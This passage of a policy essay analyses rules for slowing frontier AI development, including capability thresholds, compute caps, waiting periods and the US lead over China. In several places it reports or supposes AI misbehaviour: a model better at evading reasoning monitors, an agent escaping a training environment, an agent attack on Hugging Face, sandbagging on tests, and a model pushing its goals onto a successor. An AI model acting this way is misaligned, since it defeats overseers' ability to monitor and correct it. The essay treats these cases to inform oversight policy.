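The choice of period greatly affects how quickly each rule would work. Suppose progress suddenly speeds up from its normal pace. The table shows how many months pass before each rule gives a signal, if it relies on observed progress.

| Rule | Pace doubles | Pace triples | Pace rises fivefold |
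|---|---|---|---|
| One year's progress in 6 months (Davidson, if AI is very probably the cause) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two years' progress in 12 months (Anthropic, 2024) | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Three years' progress in 18 months (Davidson, if AI is plausibly the cause) | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| A generation in a fifth of the time (OpenAI, Critical) | Never | Never | Several |

If the pace triples overnight, Davidson's 18-month warning comes nine months after progress has reached the danger limit. Because a sudden acceleration would defeat the warning, Davidson adds a test of whether a new model can do research tasks alone. A company might use ten tasks and argue that a model that fails more than half of them could not greatly speed up research. The test only has to be easy enough that any dangerous model would pass if it tried, so the company would not need to measure the speed-up itself. It could run the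 test before giving the model to its researchers.

These thresholds also apply to different things. Davidson counts only software progress, while Anthropic's benchmark scores also rise when it trains with more compute. If software and compute had previously contributed equally, and compute has kept to its old pace, as METR believes, software must now be improving 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real split, and Davidson uses a different reference period. Still, the same data could put a company just short of a threshold for doubling overall progress and close to one for tripling software progress.

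### Capability outrunning safety

A fast pace might be acceptable if safety work kept up. The last of five principles for a law in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is to pace the frontier itself. The central idea, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is to block models "that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The rule would cover training as well as deployment. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers it to a cap on compute and would let a qualified agency such as CAISI set the thresholds.

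On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. The main condition for passing the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing.

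Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because tests of a model's other safeguards are worth little if the model can hide what it is doing. It may also be a demanding condition. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra reports that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A rule that allowed no loss of monitorability between models might have blocked GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

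"Corresponding improvements" in safety are hard to define because safety has no unit. If an ECI score rises by ten points, nobody can say how much security must improve to match. A regulator would probably do better to set a pass mark for each safeguard, such as requiring monitors to catch 99% of the sabotage attempts that testers stage. The pass mark would have to rise over time, because if AI does ten times as much of a company's research, the same failure rate lets through about ten times as many real attempts.

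The AI Futures Project would combine capability and safety in a single estimate of risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average. The project's example is 1% a month. At that rate, three companies would create a total risk of about 42% over a year and a half of rapid progress, close to the 40% that the project thinks the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. The project calls this enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The estimates would rest on judgements about events that have never happened, so they would be less precise than they look. Companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby the assessors.

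### Milestones

The AI Futures Project is more confident about a milestone it calls Automated Coder. AI reaches it when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The project's members want governments to slow development aggressively from roughly that point, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

The definition is vivid but hard to test, because no company will ever face that choice. Officials would have to infer the answer from what engineers still do, or run trials in which one team works without AI and another without engineers. A company that expected the milestone to bring restrictions could also keep engineers on the payroll to make them seem indispensable.

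The project warns that waiting is dangerous, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Governments may also change their minds in the meantime. Full automation of research would come even later. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A milestone is probably more useful as a deadline for having a policy ready than as a signal to start writing one.

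### Incidents

So far, incidents have prompted more action than any measured threshold. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* names the July attack on Hugging Face as one of two developments that hardened Amodei's views before his September essay. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment.

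Companies made these decisions after the event. An incident trigger would set the response in advance. For example, any model that attacks an outside system would go offline until independent investigators understand why. The main advantage is that such an event is easier to recognise than a change of slope and needs no baseline. It also persuades people who distrust benchmarks. But the trigger responds only after some harm has happened, and a model careful enough not to get caught will not activate it.

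The number of incidents reported depends on how the law defines them. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack injured nobody, so it would not meet this test. A wider definition would catch more near misses, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for them, since a company that investigates thoroughly would have more to report. Officials would also need to know how much work the agents do, because if companies run ten times as many agents, incidents will rise tenfold even if each agent behaves as well as before.

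### The missing numbers

Neither November proposal gives a number. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't. Diario TI says the same of the thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle. It also cites Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive's essays propose. Someone who proposes a threshold without giving its value commits to very little, so such suspicions are hard to dispel.

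Other critics reject the approach altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid arguments about successive thresholds, but officials would still need a way to recognise such a system, preferably before anyone built it.

Altman defended the proposal only as "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei leaves the values to an agency, which could revise them without asking the legislature each time.

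Karnofsky (2024) gave a fuller reply two years earlier in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He defends companies' vague early commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that", comparing them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to discover its faults. He argues that producing mature risk management by research alone could take decades. He suggests that critics worry less about missing rigour and check how often companies revise their commitments, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

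I find this argument convincing for voluntary policies, which a company can correct quickly. It is weaker for a law that lets officials block a training run, because a company that might lose billions of dollars needs to know how to comply. The law can let an agency choose the number later, but it should at least name the agency, set a deadline and state what happens if the agency misses it.

OpenAI could also propose a provisional threshold now, such as a log-perplexity of 0.7, near which Pachocki expects new capabilities. That threshold might be wrong, but outsiders could examine it. According to the IFP report, concrete thresholds also have a political advantage. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about how far automated research can go, so a sceptic may accept a rule for a speed-up he doesn't expect.

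Agreeing on a measurement would not settle how governments should respond to it. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) began from the observation that experts disagree widely about what measured progress in AI's research ability implies. Some expect it to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects will be dramatic.

### Designing the response

This kind of disagreement is a reason to make the response gradual. The Basel buffer grows with the credit gap, so a small error in measuring the gap changes the requirement only slightly. With a single cut-off, the same error could determine whether development continues as usual or halts.

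Officials could use the false-alarm rates worked out earlier to arrange the steps for AI. An alarm set 2 ECI points above the baseline would go off needlessly in most years, so it should trigger only extra tests. At 4 points, officials could demand monthly data from companies and open a formal review. They would consider a restriction only at 6 points, where false alarms are rare, and only if the tests and the review supported it. METR's template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier is similar. If any of several conditions stops holding, the company begins more intensive tests for hazardous capabilities and adopts safeguards to match.

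The steps can include incentives as well as prohibitions. IFP proposes that the government set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. When a company exceeded one, incentives would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research or to spreading the use of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than today's, and a false alarm would do less harm than it would under a prohibition.

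A restriction also needs a threshold for ending it that is lower than the threshold for starting it. Suppose a rule restricts training at 4 points above the baseline and lifts the restriction below 4. If the true gap is 4 points and readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about half of the readings will fall on each side of the threshold, and the restriction will keep starting and stopping. If officials lift it only below 2 points, about one reading in six will be low enough to end it, so the restriction will change less often and companies can plan more easily.

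A restriction triggered by pace or by distance from a baseline can end when that measurement falls again. Capability itself will not fall, so a restriction triggered by a capability level would last forever unless something else could end it. In OpenAI's proposal, proof of adequate safeguards would end it.

An expiry date gives some protection against a restriction that outlasts its purpose. Officials would have to show every six or twelve months that the danger still existed, and the original vote would be easier to win. But companies might wait for the restriction to lapse, or store up training data and plans for that day. The thresholds should expire as well, since any fixed amount of compute or ECI score will mean something different in two years. Renewing them on a schedule is safer than renewing them after a crisis, when officials are more likely to set them in reaction to the latest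 scandal.

Under voluntary policies, the company itself decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic chose to delay its next model and also chose how to judge when the delay should end, and that nobody outside the company could check even the original date. Outside testing does not solve this by itself. Mowshowitz notes that the major companies already have their models tested before release, but doubts that the tests have any "teeth".

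Letting officials decide creates other risks. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that applied equally to everyone. An automatic rule removes that discretion, but it also means no one can disregard a misleading reading, as Sahm did in 2024.

A reasonable compromise is to start extra tests and data requests automatically once a reading passes the threshold, but leave restrictions, which are more burdensome, to an agency. The agency would then have, say, 30 days to impose a restriction or publish its reasons for not doing so. If it did neither, a temporary restriction would take effect, so officials could not ignore the reading without explaining themselves publicly.

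## Ways to slow development

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote in September that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He assumed that researchers would use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule can gain time only by reducing an input to development, such as compute or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently.

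| Rule | What officials would measure | How soon it could start | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop to frontier training | Incidents, or a large departure from the baseline | Almost at once | Officials replace it with a rule that allows training |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | ECI scores, including those of internal models | A small pilot now, the full shares once auditors are in place | Officials lower the shares in steps |
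| Cap on capabilities research | Verified records of compute use | January 2027, in the proposal | Officials raise the cap in steps |
| Age limit on models used for research | The date a model finished training | Once auditors can recognise AI research in a model's activity | Officials shorten the required age |
| Waiting period for new models | Whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones | Already in use at Anthropic, for 14 days | It expires for each model |
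| Ceiling on risk | Assessors' estimates | Last, since it needs the most preparation | Officials raise the ceiling |
| Limits on data centres | Electricity supply or chips installed | Permits at once, effects years later | Construction resumes, which also takes years |
| Indefinite halt | Training compute, and progress in making AI safe | After an international agreement | No set end |

### A temporary stop

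The AI Futures Project published four options for American regulation in August. The simplest is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Nobody could train a frontier model, but hospitals and businesses would keep the AI they already have. The project thinks the US government could do this today with essentially no preparation.

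A stop may delay progress by less time than it lasts. Companies could generate training data beforehand and keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models during the stop, so development would restart from a better position. The project treats a stop as a temporary measure while officials prepare a rule that lets training resume, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

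### Rationing compute

The project's second option allows some training. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Unlike a complete shutdown, this would let companies keep earning revenue.

A company could get around the first share by having a customer generate training data with its models and send the data back, or by training on records of what customers do. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Auditors with employee-like access would check that compute reported as serving customers is actually used for that, though interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

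Most research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator could rarely separate the two. Requiring companies to publish their safety research would discourage them from using their safety compute to improve their models, because a company that did so would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies would be reluctant to test their production code in experiments they had to publish, so the safety research might be less relevant to the models people use. The project would start the safety compute share at about 5%, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much progress in capabilities.

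Officials would adjust both shares using a measure like the ECI that includes private benchmarks. If a company made its models underperform on the tests, auditors could usually detect it, according to the project, by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether a hidden ability appears.

The project's model assumes that the shares take effect at Automated Coder, its milestone for the full automation of software engineering. It also assumes that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capabilities research effectively gets 10%. The modelling showed that with any fixed share, most of the extra time comes at fairly low levels of capability, but the project would rather have it later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger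 felipecalerof makes the same objection to pauses. He proposes adjustable limits on research compute and a tax on deploying models above a certain level of capability.

Larsen and Dean's November proposal, also for the AI Futures Project, has just two parts: a verified disclosure of how each company uses its compute, and a cap on the share that goes to capabilities research. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. An independent auditor would verify the shares before the company published them.

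In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the period when automated research speeds up further research.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock, research compute will return to its original level after about 15 months, which puts it about 15 months behind its old course. The real delay could be somewhat shorter because researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. Research compute would still grow under a fixed percentage cap. To hold it steady, officials would have to lower the cap from 15% to about 4.5% after one year and to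 1.4% after two.

The obvious way to cheat is to keep some chips out of the records. Companies could also dispute what counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define precisely. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. They also think a year is most likely too little time to prevent AI from taking control, so governments should use that year to set up something more durable. Disclosure would be useful even without a cap, because a company that slowed down voluntarily could prove it to its competitors.

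### Restricting the models that do research

The AI Futures Project's third option restricts which models companies may use for AI research, rather than how much compute. Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Unlike a fixed share of compute, this would slow progress more at high levels of capability than at low ones. The public would also get new models before the companies' own researchers did, and the rule would delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training.

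The rule's effect depends on how fast AI is improving. At 15 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the newest. Estimates of how much each point adds to research productivity ranged from about 4% to 9%, so the newest model would make researchers 1.6 to 2.6 times as productive as the older one would. If the pace doubled, the gap would be 22 points and the newest model would make them 2.4 to 7 times as productive. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect on productivity.

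Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would also need a firm definition of a model's age. Otherwise a company could keep training an old model and claim that its age hadn't changed.

Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of the same idea. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models, though it could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod that keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

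Häggström's total of 84 days for six such waits is correct only if nothing progresses during them, but researchers would keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes them 1.5 times as productive, 14 days with the old one achieve what would take about nine days with the new one. Each wait would then delay progress by about five days, or about a month over six generations. On the same assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by four to six months. That is a meaningful delay, but well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

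The law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Without a numerical threshold, a company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that it didn't have to delay any of them.

### A ceiling on risk

The project considers pace an imperfect proxy for what matters, so its preferred long-term rule is a limit on risk, such as the 1% a month described earlier. The main advantage is that companies would benefit from any measure that made them safer. Suppose staff catch a model trying to make its successor share its goals. Halving the company's research compute might help a little, but the urgent step is to take that model out of use, and a company near its risk limit would have to do so. The company might also choose an AI design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor.

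A ceiling would delay AI most when assessors thought it most dangerous, so nobody can say in advance how much time the ceiling would gain. A monthly assessment also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will take years to produce results, and it may not account for the danger that someone steals a model and develops it elsewhere. The project warns that a poor version of the ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game.

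### Data centres and an indefinite halt

Limiting data centre construction is too slow a way to respond to a warning. Epoch AI notes that the largest data centres take years to build, from about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt expansion in Abilene, Texas, to four or five for Meta's Hyperion. Refusing a permit would therefore affect AI mainly in the late 2020s, and companies could keep improving their models with the chips they already have. They could also build in another state or country. If the government later changed its mind, building the missing capacity would take just as long.

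Data centres are the part of AI that American voters have been most willing to restrict. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Most of the federal bills that the law firm lists concern electricity costs, water and emissions. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from data centres' costs and change federal permitting. Any effect on the pace of AI would be a side effect, and nobody would have used a baseline to decide how large it should be.

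The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development of more advanced AI indefinitely. The regime that Barnett analysed depends on a compute threshold, which better algorithms would undermine. Given his estimates, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to between 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Inspectors would have to monitor more chips as the threshold fell. If the regime held, it could delay superintelligence by decades.

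An indefinite pause also needs a test for when to lift it, and that test would have to show that people can control systems nobody has yet built. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question is useful because fear of rivals is no reason to reject a pause that binds them too.

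### What the pauses of 2026 did

Companies have already tried slowing down on their own. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the pause in training models for release lasted only two weeks, and that the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out within a week of that date, with an ECI score slightly above Epoch's trend line.

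According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said its second pause, in September, came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it could not tell whether rivals were following comparable standards. By the end of November, OpenAI had nevertheless released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company moved dozens of people into security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100 to this work. It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems and built restricted computing environments to make its models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue. Separately, Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until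 it can detect misuse better.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI, though the company had been listed for less than two weeks and the rise may have had other causes. Competition could be a bigger problem. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

None of these pauses would be visible in a baseline. At Epoch's rate of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point and six weeks is about 1.6 points, while record scores typically differ from the trend line by 1.2 points. Officials would easily notice a year's delay, which would amount to 14 points. To judge a short pause, they would have to look at what the company did with the time. Anthropic's list of repairs is a start, but it is self-reported.

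Companies might pause for longer if they could agree to pause together, but such an agreement could break American competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could see the agreement as competitors conspiring to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. The exemption would cost little and would not force any company to slow down.

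### What governments can do now

The European Union can do more than demand documents. Under Articles 92 and 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can keep a model away from European customers, but they would not let the Commission stop an American company from training a model or using it internally to build the next one.

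The US government relies on companies' cooperation. The executive order that Trump signed in June invites companies to give the government early access to their frontier models, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a voluntary collaboration. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, which the signed order cut to 30 days, according to PPC Land. Six chief executives signed the White House accord with Trump in September, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is also voluntary. Neither document limits how fast a company can develop AI.

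A binding rule would probably need an act of Congress. The AI Futures Project thinks that some of its options would not need a new law, but that an agency with the power to compel audits may need one. Wiblin notes that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to vote for it.

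Trump would probably veto any bill that openly slows AI. He recently declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Democrats are also divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI on the first day, while Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and investigations early in 2027, but says many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

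The public is more united than Congress. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. He thinks Congress would reach a veto-proof majority only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and he wants people to draft good legislation before one happens. A law might also slow development indirectly. Members of both parties dislike the idea that China could steal American models, and Wiblin suggests a bill requiring companies to fix their security before training more powerful ones. A strict enough standard could delay frontier training by months.

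### Objections

Häggström argues that companies on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting period unless others have to as well. But Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader that stopped alone would delay the frontier by only those few months. Supporters of a unilateral stop call their position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and most of the delay would have to come from raising awareness, by persuading governments to stop everyone else.

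Other critics think the proposals go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. How serious this problem is depends on the rule. A compute cap leaves officials little discretion, and the AI Futures Project argues that it would make bribery easier to catch. A ceiling on assessed risk leaves them more discretion, so they would need to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

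Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and then use them to keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would protect most startups but not one trying to reach the frontier. A percentage cap on research compute would tend to preserve companies' relative positions, because a challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth of the leader's research compute if both were limited to 15%. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that no intervention should create a regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a small set of companies.

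A slowdown can also make progress faster once it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's international plan, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world kept adding chips. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day. Anyone who broke the agreement could also use the improved algorithms it had forbidden.

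The problem would be much smaller for a one-year cap. If compute grew 3.3-fold during the year, a later explosion would, by the same estimate, be about 2.3 times as fast as one that began when the cap did. Officials could reduce the shock by raising the cap gradually.

For a longer slowdown, Forethought leans towards limiting chips and data centres first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if they needed it, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that people had come to depend on. The drawback is that better software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Forethought also thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable by adding compute than by using new algorithms, because a larger model can keep reasoning in words that people can read.

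## How a lead over rival countries limits a slowdown

American limits would not bind Chinese companies, so a government that wants to slow development also needs a baseline for its rivals. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, saw a similar lead as a reason not to slow down at all. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

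### How far behind China is

Researchers usually estimate the lead by finding how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI's average is about seven months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lead on cyber tasks at four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By late November, American companies had released much stronger models and the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that China could fall nine months behind.

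Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ partly because they use different tests, and developers can train on published questions. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Release dates also understate the gap, because Chinese companies tend to release new models sooner after finishing them than American companies do. ChinaTalk would add two months to Epoch's estimate of the gap for this reason. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), agrees that unreleased American models may be widening the gap, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

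The estimated lead also depends on when it is measured. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September. Even without such swings, the lead is harder to measure than either country's progress because it is affected by the errors in both. If each country's record scores miss their trend line by 1.2 ECI points, the typical error in Epoch's data, the difference between them will typically be wrong by about 1.7 points, or 1.4 months of progress. A true lead of seven months could easily be measured as less than six or more than eight.

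All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap. A government planning a slowdown needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower can advance as fast as the leader did, and China may not be able to do that without American work to follow.

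### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another, known as drafting. The best-known form of this in AI is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate as prompting one model for outputs that a developer then uses to train a different model. Companies can use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to use it on theirs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. By September, it had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months.

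Distillation can be very effective. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

A follower can also adopt methods that the leader has already shown to work, and it can buy specialised training data and practice tasks for much less a few months after the leader did. Its researchers read American blog posts and hear about ideas from colleagues, and spies may steal a model.

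IFP estimates that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American labs a 13-month lead. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to Epoch's seven-month gap and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

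The estimate that compute alone should give a 13-month lead looks reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 16 times the effective compute is worth about 18 ECI points, or a little over 14 months at 15 points a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, so a 16-fold advantage would mean 14 to 29 months. The estimate for distillation is weaker because it relies on a few experiments. It also fits badly with the extra two months for unreleased models. If the real lead is nine months and compute alone should give 13, then China makes up only four months by following American labs, and it depends on American work less than ChinaTalk claims.

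### What a slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. A 16-fold advantage in compute is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose 3.25 months, or a quarter of that lead.

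The table extends this calculation. It shows two cases because nobody knows whether a country that follows the leader makes up a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap.

| American compute still in use | Advantage over China | Lead if China cannot follow | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
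| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

ChinaTalk's conclusion holds up well if the United States gives up half its compute, but it is much less secure if the country keeps only a quarter. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would leave slightly less than a quarter of research compute. The lead would shrink gradually as companies trained new models under the cap, so officials would have some time to notice and raise it.

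Delaying releases, by contrast, could shrink the lead in released models without shrinking the true lead, which is measured by internal models. Suppose China is seven months behind released American models and nine months behind internal ones, and American companies start holding every new model back for an extra six months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, they would soon be only one month behind the released models but still nine months behind the internal ones. However, they would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each new American model. If that set them back by the full six months, the true lead would grow to 15 months. ChinaTalk expects the true lead to hold steady and perhaps widen.

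A government that tracked only released models would see the American lead over China fall from seven months to one during a release delay. It might then abandon the delay, even though the actual lead had not shrunk. To judge a release delay, officials need scores for internal American models, as they do for the domestic baseline.

How long the leading country can slow down without losing its lead depends on whether its rival slows down too. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The project puts the US lead at four to eight months, so for catching up to take a year, China would have to slow to between a third and two thirds of its present pace.

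If American companies halted development, Chinese progress probably wouldn't slow immediately. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they had matched them. Having no leader to learn from would slow them most when they tried to go further. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks distillation can help a company catch up but makes it hard to overtake. A government that could accept a tie would therefore have more time for caution than one that insists on staying ahead.

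American companies made distillation much harder this autumn, which provides some direct evidence. Anthropic says early results show that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that the new safeguards slowed Zhipu and Moonshot. But Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If a slowdown left out even one strong American company, Chinese companies could still distill that company's models.

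Chinese companies also have ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, these companies can see the code it writes and the steps it takes to write it, then test that code and train on whatever works. Coding is the skill that matters most for automated research, so the most dangerous capability for them to copy may also be the hardest to protect.

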